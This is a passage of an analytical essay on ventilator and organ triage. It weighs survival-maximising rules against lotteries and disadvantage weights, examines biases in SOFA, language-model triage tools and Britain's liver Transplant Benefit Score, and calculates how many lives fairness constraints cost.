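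A defender can correctly answer that leaving out disadvantage gives it a weight of zero, and that the survival bands are no less arbitrary, but this does not justify one point over half a point. A better answer is that designers can calculate how much each weight would reduce expected survival and adjust the weight accordingly. Software does not need wide bands, so a program could instead add a fixed number of percentage points to a disadvantaged patient's estimated chance of survival. The bonus would then never put a patient ahead of someone whose chance was better by more than that amount. Pittsburgh also provides for an outside team to look for unintended disparities, and its findings could show whether a weight is too large or too small.

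### Injustice from outside the hospital

John Hick and Dan Hanfling, who have long worked on crisis standards of care, argue in *Social Factors and Critical Care Triage* (2021) that the intensive care unit is the wrong place to correct for historical inequity. They would send more testing, vaccines and early treatment to deprived areas, where everybody benefits. They object to choosing between individual patients on the basis of historical inequity and see no precedent for doing so.

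White and Lo answer in *From the Authors* (2021) that they want to reduce how much present-day unfairness in housing, work and access to care affects who survives the pandemic, rather than compensate anyone for slavery or segregated medicine, which would take much larger policies. A hospital that refuses someone a ventilator because of an illness caused by bad housing adds to the harm done by that housing, even if the hospital is not responsible for it.

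The correction fits that argument only loosely, because everyone from a deprived area gets the point, including patients whose chance of survival the area never affected. The Pittsburgh framework gives a second reason for the point, which is that some mortality scores overestimate the risk of death for Black patients. If so, correcting the scores would save more lives. Designers should keep the two adjustments separate, since only compensating for a real difference in prognosis reduces the number of survivors.

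### An address as evidence

Hick and Hanfling also object that some residents of deprived areas are privileged, while a person a few blocks away may be much poorer and sicker. Patients could then get or be denied a ventilator because of their address alone.

White and Lo reply that doctors already accept this kind of error when they predict survival. If a score gives 100 patients a 75% risk of death and a hospital refuses them all, 25 people die who would have lived with treatment. White and Lo see no reason to allow probabilities for survival but not for disadvantage. The comparison is only partly sound, because nobody can know in advance which 25 would live, whereas a hospital could find out whether a particular patient is poor. Pittsburgh answers that staff cannot investigate each patient's circumstances during triage, which it aims to complete within 90 minutes. A program with access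 to health records could sometimes find out more, for example by checking whether a patient has Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

The index is a less reliable guide to race than to poverty. In the antibody lottery, 45% of Black patients and 14% of white patients lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, so Black patients were three times as likely to get a second entry. But more than half of Black patients did not get one, and 79% of the patients who did were white, because most patients in the lottery were white. This is not a problem if the aim is to help people from poor areas. A hospital that wants to reduce racial disparities would need to know how closely race and neighbourhood disadvantage overlap among its own patients.

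## Whether predicted survival is accurate enough to decide who is treated

White and Lo defend using a patient's address partly by arguing that survival predictions are also wrong about many individuals. These errors are a problem for the survival-maximising rule too. Nobody knows a patient's true chance of survival, so a program has to rank patients by its estimates, and it saves the most lives only if those estimates put patients in the right order.

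Suppose a program correctly identifies the patient with the 60% chance in a fraction *a* of the 100 pairs. The expected number of survivors is 60*a* + 40(1 − *a*), which equals 40 + 20*a*. A program that is right in 90% of pairs saves 58 people, and one that is right in 70% saves 54. At 50% it saves 50, the same as a coin toss. The survival-maximising rule saves ten more people than a coin toss only if the program never picks the wrong patient.

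Errors also make a program look better than it is, because the patients with the highest estimates tend to be those whose chances it has overestimated. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, but the program estimates 40% for half of them and 60% for the other half, at random. If it chooses the patient with the higher estimate from each pair, it will choose someone with an estimate of 60% in three pairs out of four. It would forecast 55 survivors from 100 pairs, but only 50 of the chosen patients would live.

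### SOFA's errors

Statisticians judge a prediction score by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score separates patients who survive from those who die. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients with a predicted 70% chance of survival do survive. A score can rank patients well but overestimate everyone's risk of death, or be right on average but barely distinguish one patient from another.

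SOFA's designers did not mean it to predict deaths, and the 2025 update improved its discrimination only slightly. Schmidt and Roberts (2021), in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) and revised ventilator triage guidance*, note that leading experts had already called the score unfit for triage on scientific grounds. They add that it is unfair to Black patients, and cite four studies:

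- Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that a triage system like Idaho's placed more than 80% of Black patients in the lower priority categories, and wrongly kept more than 9% out of the highest one.
- William Miller and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death and wrongly moved more than 15% of them from the highest priority to the intermediate one.
- In a simulation with COVID-19 patients in Chicago, Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2 and white patients 7.5. Triage by SOFA alone gave ventilators to 44% of the Black patients and 54% of the white ones.
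- Shireen Roy and colleagues found that hospitals would have denied care to Black COVID-19 patients whose outcomes were similar to those of white patients.

The Chicago figures alone do not show an error. If the Black patients were sicker and more likely to die, a survival-maximising rule would give them fewer ventilators even with perfect predictions. The other three studies are better evidence against SOFA because they report mistaken classifications or similar outcomes. Such errors can arise from the kidney part of the score, which depends on creatinine. Somebody with long-standing kidney disease can lose priority because their creatinine is high, even if the current infection has not harmed their kidneys.

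These errors can cause avoidable deaths as well as being unfair. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient need the same ventilator, and this happens in 100 pairs. Each Black patient has a 55% chance of survival with the ventilator, but the score underestimates it at 48%. Each white patient has a 50% chance, which the score estimates correctly. The program gives every ventilator to the white patient and saves 50 people on average. With a corrected score, it would save 55. Both defenders and critics of the survival-maximising rule therefore have reason to want the score corrected.

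Hospitals may keep using a faulty score after its flaws are known. Idaho activated its crisis rules in September 2021 and ranked patients by SOFA. Schmidt and Roberts point out that a revised version of the guidance Idaho had adopted, published in December 2020, had already dropped SOFA. They found outdated rules based on the same guidance in Montana and New Jersey.

### Records of past care

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead a hospital about whom to treat, because developers train it on patients' outcomes under past care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of patients who have historically received worse treatment than others. An accurate model predicts worse outcomes for them. If doctors then withhold a scarce treatment because of that prediction, the group does badly again,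 and the new deaths seem to confirm the prediction.

Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to reduce overtreatment, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and offers radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain least from it. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model's discrimination looks as good as before or better.

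van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting, in which the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment never harms either group, and the hospital now treats only the group with the better predicted outcome, the AUC stays the same or rises. If the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that has lost it, the change has harmed that group. A rising AUC is therefore compatible with patients dying because of the model.

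Calibration is no safer as a test. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and stays well calibrated once doctors act on it, it has not changed patients' outcomes. Either doctors treat the same people as before, or they have changed treatment only for people whom it does not affect. A useful model should usually become less well calibrated, because patients who get better care after a poor prognosis do better than predicted.

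In crisis triage, some patients would go without a ventilator whichever score was used, but the same problem makes a bad score hard to detect. The table shows three ways of choosing whom to treat in the 100 pairs. The last column gives the AUC that the hospital would calculate afterwards if it counted the chosen patients as having the better scores.

| How the program chooses | Expected survivors | AUC afterwards |
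|---|---|---|
| Always the patient at 60% | 60 | 0.86 |
| At random | 50 | 0.83 |
| Always the patient at 40% | 40 | 0.81 |

The program that always chooses the wrong patient has a respectable-looking AUC of 0.81 because all 100 people it refused died. A hospital could see from its records that only 40% of its ventilated patients had survived, but not that the patients it refused would have done better if ventilated.

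### Two predictions for each liver

Since 2018, Britain has used a program of this kind to match donated livers to patients by predicted benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that manages organ donation, previously offered livers to transplant centres by region, and doctors at each centre chose the recipient according to need. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, a program scores patients on the waiting list across the country for each liver, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer, which doctors can decline. The scheme covers livers from donors who died after brain injury, about half of the supply. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to the nearest centre.

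The program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. It uses two statistical models. The first estimates how long the patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and the second how long they would survive after receiving this particular liver. Both count only the next five years, so neither estimate can exceed 1,826 days. The score is the second estimate minus the first, in days:

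score = expected days alive with the liver − expected days alive without it

This is a form of survival benefit, measured by time lived rather than by the number of survivors. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated allocation by each model alone and by the two combined, using records not used to build the models. They compared deaths on the waiting list and total years lived, and chose the combined score.

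This calculation is unsuitable for some patients, such as those who need a transplant because of unusual complications of liver disease. The scheme ranks these patients by waiting time and sends about 10% of livers, chosen at random, to their list. So even this survival-maximising scheme includes a small lottery between lists, though not between individual patients.

### Deaths on the waiting list

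Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that people lived longer after joining it. Survival after transplantation did not get worse. The program used the score to offer 68% of the livers from brain-dead donors in that period.

Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list has ranged from 6% to 12% since 2018, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted the scheme for part of this time, and several centres closed temporarily, so the years with the highest rates do not show that the score had stopped working. For the same reason, comparing the years before and after 2018 cannot show how much of the early improvement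 was due to the score.

The scheme has also needed repairs. In September 2019, an untested software change affected which patients appeared on the list of offers and took eight days to remove. Statisticians updated the models in October 2022. The models for patients without cancer included whether the patient was already in hospital. This was a statistically significant predictor, but NHS Blood and Transplant set its weight to zero in May 2023 after its advisers discussed it.

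### Younger patients and the five-year limit

The score moved livers from younger patients to older ones, and younger patients and their doctors have struggled to understand why. Its predictions for 1,808 people assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023 help to explain the shift. Older and younger patients there had equally severe liver disease on the standard British measure, but very different benefit scores.

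| Median prediction within five years | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 days | 706 days |

Predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days between the two age groups, because most patients in both groups live through most of the five years. Nearly all of the difference between the scores comes from survival without a transplant. The scheme is supposed to balance urgency against outcome, but it ranks these two age groups almost entirely by urgency.

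A longer limit could reverse the order. Suppose the older patient would live for 12 years after the transplant and the younger one for 30. If the estimates of their survival without a transplant stay the same, the older patient would gain about 11 years and the younger one about 28. The five-year limit excludes most of those years, so a program could predict every death within five years correctly and still give the liver to the patient who would gain fewer years of life.

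The shift is easier to defend if the aim is to save lives rather than years. An older patient likely to die within nine months needs this liver, while a younger one who can probably live more than two years may get a later one. Death rates also became more equal across age groups after the scheme began. But waiting can do harm. In the Edinburgh predictions, some older patients would probably have received an offer while their disease was too mild to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients would have had to become severely ill first. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank patients by urgency and not by this kind of benefit score, did not favour older patients.

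The estimate that younger patients live much longer without a transplant is also uncertain. The sickest people on a waiting list often get a liver first, so there is no record of how long they would have survived without one. If doctors tended to choose the younger patients who were deteriorating fastest for transplant, those left on the list would make younger patients as a group look safer than they were. Short follow-up adds to the uncertainty.

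Similar gaps in the data could put patients with liver cancer at a disadvantage. These patients may come off the list because their tumour has grown too large for a transplant, even though their liver still works fairly well. If the data used to build a model stop at that point, the model will miss many of the deaths that follow, overestimate how long people with cancer survive without a transplant, and give them too low a score. Liver cancer made up 20% of new adult non-emergency registrations in the year before the scheme and 17% in 2024/25, but these figures do not show whether those patients' scores are accurate. NHS Blood and Transplant also found that the ages and diseases of the people who received livers from brain-dead donors had changed significantly between periods. This needs explaining, though it does not prove that anybody lost out unfairly.

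NHS Blood and Transplant then began a formal review of whether to keep or change the scheme. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity that helped to collect patients' views, describes prediction as the main difficulty with each of the possible aims. Doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant, but find it hard to predict how long someone will live after one, and the benefit of a transplant depends on both. The Trust expected the final report, with recommendations, by summer 2025. The October 2025 monitoring review still describes a scheme based on the score and lists no change after the one in May 2023.

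### The Core-MG case

In Brazil, a family has blamed a program's score for a patient's death. On 19 May 2026 the state of Minas Gerais launched Core-MG, a system for allocating hospital beds. Two weeks later Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, went into a small hospital with suspected gallstones and quickly got worse. Her family went to court to speed up her transfer to intensive care, but she waited about five days for a bed some 300 km away and died within hours of reaching it. Her death certificate gives septic shock as the cause, and examiners were also investigating botulism, according to Главком's *У Бразилії померла жінка, її родина звинувачує штучний інтелект* (2026).

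Her sister, who is also the family's lawyer, told a Brazilian news outlet that the system had scored Molina at 6.8 when she should have been a 10, so a patient at 6.9 would go ahead of her. IBTimes UK reports her claim that the system would not accept a higher score because of the test results it kept receiving. The state health department denies that Core-MG harmed Molina. Tiền Phong's *Brazil* reports the department's position that staff registered her immediately, that doctors still oversee transfers, and that the system did not change the clinical criteria or how hospitals find beds. Local authorities have separately challenged Core-MG in court, arguing that it disrupts transfers.

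Nobody has shown publicly that a different score would have got her a bed sooner, or that an earlier bed would have saved her. The case is also not evidence against maximising expected survival, because Core-MG ranked patients by severity. If the family is right, the system underestimated how ill she was, and a program that maximises expected survival could make the same error.

### Stigmatising labels in emergency records

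Language models can also make errors that depend on how staff describe a patient. In a study published in October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested this on emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source language models which should go first. With only neutral clinical information, all three did well above chance. The researchers then added details to the records and looked for changes in the models' choices.

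*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports on 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail about patients. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department had a harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it turned the choice away from the patient who later deteriorated. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. More stigmatising wording, such as "Active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" instead of "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", caused between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes.

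Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. This is reassuring about these models, but not about a score like SOFA, whose racial errors come from clinical measurements and so remain even when nobody enters the patient's race. The models compared two patients at a time rather than a full waiting room, and the size of the effects varied a lot from model to model. Jarrett therefore recommends testing each tool against real patients' outcomes before a hospital uses it.

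People also make many errors. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff gave the wrong priority to about a third of the most urgent patients. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to receive too low a priority. A hospital should therefore compare a program with the nurses who would otherwise make the decision. The Jarrett figures are not enough to make that comparison, because choosing between two patients is a different task from assigning one patient a level of urgency.

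### What better data would fix

Better data would fix many of the racial errors. A hospital can compare its predictions with the outcomes of each group, ideally in ordinary times, when most patients who need a ventilator get one. If a patient is refused a ventilator, the hospital can't observe what would have happened with one. The hospital might then give the program each patient's race as an input, but a ban on using protected traits could rule that out. Replacing the misleading measurement would avoid conflict with the ban. The stigma test suggests a similar check for language models, in which researchers change one phrase and see whether the ranking changes.

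If doctors have always chosen who gets a treatment, more records of the same kind will not show how much it helps. Measuring that requires comparing similar patients who did and did not receive it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial that gives a prediction tool to randomly chosen caregivers but not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. This can show whether the tool saves lives overall, even though nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A lottery for ventilators would also produce useful evidence, because chance rather than a doctor's judgement would decide who was treated.

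Even perfect estimates would leave some uncertainty. Suppose a hospital ventilated all 200 patients in the 100 pairs and knew exactly who had a 60% chance of survival and who had a 40% chance. Many at 60% would die and many at 40% would live, so the AUC would be only 0.60. Better tests might divide the patients more finely, but if the rest is luck, more data will not raise the AUC. A low AUC can therefore mean that a score is bad or that the patients' survival is hard to predict. In this example, ranking patients by their chances would still save ten more people than a coin toss would.

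Better predictions can also raise new moral questions. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues compare two patients who are each twice as likely as average to reject a new liver, one because their immune system is likely to attack it and the other because they are likely to stop taking their medication. Someone who only wants to maximise benefit should give both the same priority. The British score may already include some predictions of behaviour, because it takes account of hepatitis C, which is associated with injecting drugs and drinking. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues see no ethically relevant difference between predicting behaviour and predicting a medical event, provided the prediction is accurate enough. But they acknowledge a serious worry that a patient could die because a program expected them to skip their medication, without ever having had the chance to take it.

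## How many lives each principle costs

Someone who rejects the survival-maximising rule should want to know how many extra deaths to expect as a result. This is the expected number of survivors under the survival-maximising rule minus the expected number under the rule a hospital adopts instead. Some principles cause almost no extra deaths, and the same principle can cause far more in one hospital than in another.

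### What a guaranteed chance costs

Take the 100 pairs of patients with 60% and 40% chances of survival, and suppose the hospital gives the patient at 40% a chance *r* of getting the ventilator. The patient at 60% then gets it with a chance of 1 − *r*, and the expected number of survivors is

60(1 − *r*) + 40*r* = 60 − 20*r*

Guaranteeing every patient with the worse prognosis a chance *r* of the ventilator therefore loses 20*r* lives. That is four lives if the chance is 20% and ten if a coin toss decides.

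The same calculation works without a lottery. The expected number of extra deaths under any rule is the number of ventilators it gives to the patient with the lower survival benefit, multiplied by the average gap in benefit in those cases. If a rule overrides the ranking in ten decisions out of 100, and the average gap in those ten is 30 percentage points, three more people are expected to die.

### Shadow prices

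A designer who can choose how strict to make a constraint also needs to know how a small change would affect survival. The number of lives saved by loosening the constraint slightly is called its shadow price, a term from mathematical optimisation. The guaranteed chance above has a shadow price of 0.2 lives per percentage point in every 100 pairs, so lowering the guarantee from 20% to 19% would save one more person in every 500 pairs.

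That loss of life is constant because every pair has the same gap in survival chances. Where patients vary more, the number of lives lost depends heavily on how a designer words the constraint. Suppose 50 of the 100 pairs have survival chances of 51% and 49%, and the other 50 have 95% and 5%.

| Constraint | Ventilators for patients with the lower prognosis | Cost in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Each of these patients has a 20% chance of the ventilator | 20 on average | 9.2 |
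| At least 20 of the 100 ventilators go to these patients | 20 | 0.4 |

The hospital can meet the quota using only the pairs that are nearly tied. Each ventilator added to the quota means 0.02 fewer lives saved until the quota reaches 50, and 0.9 fewer after that. But the quota gives no ventilators to the patients with a 5% chance of survival, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks every patient should have a chance of getting one.

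An extra ventilator would save more lives under a coin toss than under the survival-maximising rule. In the original 100 pairs, the survival-maximising rule would give it to a patient with a 40% chance, saving 0.4 lives on average. Under a coin toss, it would go to a random untreated patient, whose chance averages 50%, saving 0.5 lives. A hospital that wanted to toss coins could therefore make up the ten lost lives by buying 20 more ventilators before the crisis.

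### Six protocols at three Rochester hospitals

Nobody knows a real patient's exact chance of survival, so a hospital has to rank patients by things it can measure. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* estimates how ranking them this way affects survival, using 3,707 admissions to three hospitals around Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. All of these patients got ventilators, so the researchers knew who had survived to leave hospital, which was about 73% of them.

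Each run of the simulation drew patients at random in groups of twenty and split each group into ten pairs. There was one ventilator for every two patients, so a protocol chose one patient from each pair, and a random draw settled ties. The researchers used the real outcome for everyone chosen and assumed everyone else died. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of six protocols.

| Protocol | How it ranks patients | Survivors per 1,000 patients | Lives saved beyond a lottery | Life-years saved beyond a lottery |
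|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 391.9 | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado, 2020 | Four SOFA bands, plus points for chronic illness and age | 389.1 | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| SOFA alone | Lowest score first | 379.5 | 16.7 | 842 |
| New York, 2015 | Three SOFA bands | 375.9 | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland, 2021 | Four SOFA bands, plus points for severe chronic illness | 371.3 | 8.5 | 423 |
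| Lottery | At random | 362.8 | 0 | 0 |

A thousand patients make 500 pairs, so choosing a lottery over age bands loses 5.8 lives per 100 pairs. That is a little over half the loss from a coin toss between patients with 60% and 40% chances of survival, and it corresponds to an average gap of about 12 percentage points between the two patients in a pair. *Correction* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) replaced the study's four graphs but listed no change to these numbers.

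### Age, organ failure and wide bands

Using age bands saves 29.1 more lives than a lottery. Moving from age bands to SOFA alone loses 12.4 of them, grouping the SOFA scores into New York's three bands loses another 3.6, and replacing New York's protocol with a lottery loses the remaining 13.1.

New York's bands lose lives because they produce so many ties. About 86% of the Rochester patients had SOFA scores of 7 or below, which put them in the top band. If patients are paired at random, about three pairs in four will contain two patients from the same band, and the protocol requires a lottery to choose between them. Some people want wide bands because they think doctors should treat patients with similar conditions alike, but in these hospitals the bands lose 3.6 lives per thousand patients.

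The figure of 12.4 is a rougher estimate of the lives lost by ignoring age, as Germany's section 5c required. SOFA is a weak predictor of death, and a program that couldn't use age could still use the diagnosis, chronic illnesses and test results. A better score without age would save some of those lives. But a rule that used age together with everything else would also save more people, so the gap between the best rule with age and the best rule without it could be larger or smaller than 12.4.

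Maryland's protocol saved fewer people than New York's, although it used more information. It penalises patients who are likely to die within a year, and the researchers estimated that likelihood from a summary score of chronic illnesses. But among patients of the same age and SOFA score, those with higher illness scores were slightly more likely to leave hospital alive, so the penalty probably took ventilators from people who would have survived. The penalty is meant to favour patients who will live longer, but Maryland's protocol gained only 14 life-years per thousand patients over New York's, which is within the margin of error.

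Apart from that small reversal, the protocols rank in the same order whether we count lives or life-years, and age bands come first on both. Age bands save about 117 life-years for each additional survivor. This is longer than almost anyone lives because most of those years come from young people surviving in place of old ones. Age bands save more than 700 more life-years than Colorado's protocol but only 2.8 more lives, so someone who counts only lives would see little difference between the two.

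### Who gains from each protocol

In the Rochester records, Black patients were 56 years old on average and Hispanic patients 53, compared with 64 for white patients. Both groups also had slightly lower SOFA scores than white patients. Most of the protocols therefore favoured them. The table shows how many more lives the protocols saved than a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each group.

| Protocol | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients |
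|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| SOFA alone | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

In the Chicago simulation, by contrast, triage by SOFA gave ventilators to a smaller share of Black patients than of white ones. The Rochester researchers suspect that the results differ because of who comes to their hospitals, since another large hospital system in the area may admit more of the Black and Hispanic patients in poor health. A designer should therefore test a protocol on the records of the hospital that will use it.

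New York's protocol came closest to benefiting the three groups equally. The researchers describe choosing it for that reason as "levelling down", which means making people more equal by leaving some worse off while hardly helping anyone else. That description fits if the alternative is SOFA alone. Across all admissions, New York's protocol would save about three more white patients and 20 fewer Black and Hispanic patients. If the alternative is age bands, it would save about 25 more white patients and 70 fewer Black and Hispanic patients. The description fits less well there because, although the total is still much worse, saving 25 more white patients is more than a marginal benefit.

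### What the random pairs leave out

Pairing patients at random understates how useful any ranking could be. If the 200 patients in the hypothetical case were paired at random, half the pairs would contain two patients with equal chances, and ranking them would save no additional lives. The survival-maximising rule would then save 55 people instead of 60, and a coin toss would appear to lose five lives instead of ten.

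Based on the published survival rates for each age group, the Rochester hospitals would have saved about 42 more people per thousand than a lottery if they had ranked all 3,707 patients together and treated the youngest half, compared with 29 in the random pairs. No hospital has to choose among a whole year's patients at once, so the figure for a real crisis probably lies between the two.

Age bands are also the best of the six protocols, but nobody has shown that they maximise survival. Age, SOFA and chronic illness each helped to predict who lived, so a rule that weighted all three correctly should do better. For both reasons, 29.1 per thousand is likely to underestimate the lives lost by using a lottery.

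By contrast, assuming that everyone without a ventilator dies can overstate how many deaths a coin toss adds. Suppose the patients with 60% and 40% chances of surviving on a ventilator would have 15% and 5% chances without one. Their survival benefits would be 45 and 35 points, only ten points apart, and a coin toss would add five deaths per 100 pairs instead of ten. The assumption makes little or no difference if patients with good and bad prognoses are equally likely to survive untreated, or if hardly any of them do.

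It is less clear which way the remaining simplifications push the result. Most protocols allow ventilators to be reallocated, but the simulated patients kept theirs until they recovered or died. The simulation also ignored how long each patient needed a ventilator. The study's narrow margins of error, about 0.2 lives either way for age bands, reflect only how much the average could vary between repeated simulations of the same patients, not how much the result would differ at another hospital.

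### How scarce ventilators are

How many lives are lost by upholding a principle also depends on the size of the shortage. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, age bands saved only about five more people per thousand than a lottery. In each group of ten pairs, eight pairs had a ventilator for both patients, so the protocol had to choose between patients in only two. The Rochester researchers think that when the difference is this small, simplicity, openness and public acceptance may decide which protocol a hospital should use.

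In the simulation, the difference between protocols also shrinks when ventilators are very scarce. With one ventilator for every ten patients, eight of every ten pairs get none, and the protocol again chooses in only two. A real hospital could pick the best candidates from everyone waiting. If the Rochester hospitals had treated the youngest tenth of all their patients, they would have saved about 18 more people per thousand than with a lottery. That is fewer than the 42 for the youngest half, because there are fewer ventilators to allocate, but the proportional increase in survivors is larger, at 24% instead of 11%.

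Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in a simulation that ranked 500 invented patients together for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. The simulation measured reductions in the risk of deterioration, weighted by severity, instead of deaths. Allocating by expected benefit scored 45–60% higher than allocating at random, and 18–25% higher than treating everyone above a certain level of risk until capacity ran out. The advantage over the risk policy grew as capacity shrank. The sizes of these gains mean little for a real hospital, because the benefit policy was designed to maximise nearly the same quantity used to score it. But the risk and benefit policies relied on equally accurate predictions, so the 18–25% difference came only from choosing patients by benefit instead of risk.

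### Triage repeated every morning

In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise simulations in which small random groups compete once, as if all the patients had arrived together. Their own simulation follows 2,365 patients whom a New York City health system ventilated between March and June 2020. Rationing begins when patients need more than 250 ventilators, 95% of the number the system owned before the pandemic. Triage takes place at ten each morning, and under most of the eight strategies a patient can lose a ventilator at a later assessment. They published the method in May 2026 and left the survival results for a separate paper.

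The method suggests that Rochester's main scenario is severe. Rochester's headline figures assume five ventilators for every ten patients, but the 250 ventilators would have met 71.8% of demand at the peak of the 2020 surge, or about seven for every ten patients. With seven, only six of the ten pairs in each group would have to compete, and age bands would save roughly 17 more people per thousand than a lottery.

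The lottery results will need careful reading because the program, as Walsh and colleagues describe it, draws lots each day among all the patients who need a ventilator, apparently including those already on one. These patients spent about ten days on a ventilator on average. Even someone with a 95% chance of winning each daily draw would have only a 60% chance of winning ten in a row, and a patient who lost on the ninth day would die after eight days on a ventilator that someone else could have used. Defenders of lotteries usually have in mind a single draw whose winner keeps the ventilator. If the daily version turns out to cause many deaths, that will be partly because it keeps interrupting treatment.

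### The price of fairness

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan the use of limited resources, usually express this kind of cost as a proportion. In 2011 Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis defined the "price of fairness" as the share of the best achievable total that a planner gives up by choosing a fair allocation:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair rule) ÷ largest possible total

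Tossing a coin in the 100 pairs loses 10 of 60 survivors, or about 17%. In Rochester, a lottery results in about 7% fewer survivors than age bands, a loss of 29 people in every thousand, and New York's protocol results in about 4% fewer. Proportions make hospitals of different sizes easier to compare, but they can make a loss sound smaller.

In *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, the same three researchers, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, applied these ideas to design points systems for ranking patients on the American kidney waiting list. A planner can set limits to keep the distribution of kidneys between groups fair, and the method searches for the points system that adds the most life-years within those limits. Loosening some of the limits raised the gain in life-years by as much as 30%, which is a shadow price measured on a national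 scale.

That figure is an upper end, for certain constraints, and it counts years of life instead of lives, so it does not transfer to ventilators. Kidney patients can also often stay alive on dialysis while they wait, so a fair rule may lose years of life without causing an immediate death. The method is still useful for triage because it shows, before anyone adopts a constraint, how much survival it would sacrifice. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and Bertsimas, describes how the network that manages American transplants later worked with operations researchers at MIT to redesign its policies.

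### When the cost is small and when it is large

A principle causes no extra deaths if it never changes who gets the ventilator, and very few if it decides only between patients whose chances of survival are nearly equal. In the mixed group above, where half the pairs are at 51% and 49% and half at 95% and 5%, tossing a coin in every pair causes 23 extra deaths on average. Tossing it only in the nearly equal pairs causes half a death on average, so almost all the extra deaths come from including patients with very little chance of survival in the lottery.

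A principle causes the most extra deaths when it often favours patients who would benefit much less. This can happen if it excludes the best predictor and the hospital has nothing to replace it with, as SOFA alone failed to replace age in Rochester. A ban on reallocation can also cause many deaths. If a patient on a ventilator has only a 10% chance of surviving and a newcomer who needs it has an 80% chance, leaving the machine where it is loses 0.7 lives on average. That is about as many as are lost by choosing a patient with a 40% chance over one with a 60% chance three or four times. The total number of lives lost to the ban depends on how often such newcomers arrive while every ventilator is in use, which a simulation with no reallocation cannot measure.

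## Whether deaths may be accepted to uphold a principle

Suppose a hospital's predictions are right and it knows how many patients would die under each rule. It tosses a coin to decide who gets the ventilator in each of the 100 pairs of patients with 60% and 40% chances of survival, and on average 50 people live. If it had given each ventilator to the patient with the better chance, 60 would have lived on average.

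A critic could say that the coin toss results in ten more deaths than the survival-maximising rule would. Fifty patients with the better prognosis lose the toss, and 30 of them would have lived on a ventilator. Only 20 patients live who would have died under the other rule. The critic could add that the hospital can tell the families only that it followed a fair procedure, and that the people who chose the procedure were not among those who died.

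The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a general version of this complaint in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He thought people who keep moral rules at the expense of human welfare must answer a charge of heartlessness, because they seem to prefer "abstract conformity to a rule" to preventing suffering. He attributed some conflicts between rules and welfare to confusion, or even to superstitious "rule worship". But he thought that in the most attractive rule-based theories, the conflicts come from principles of justice and fairness. A lottery for ventilators rests on such a principle.

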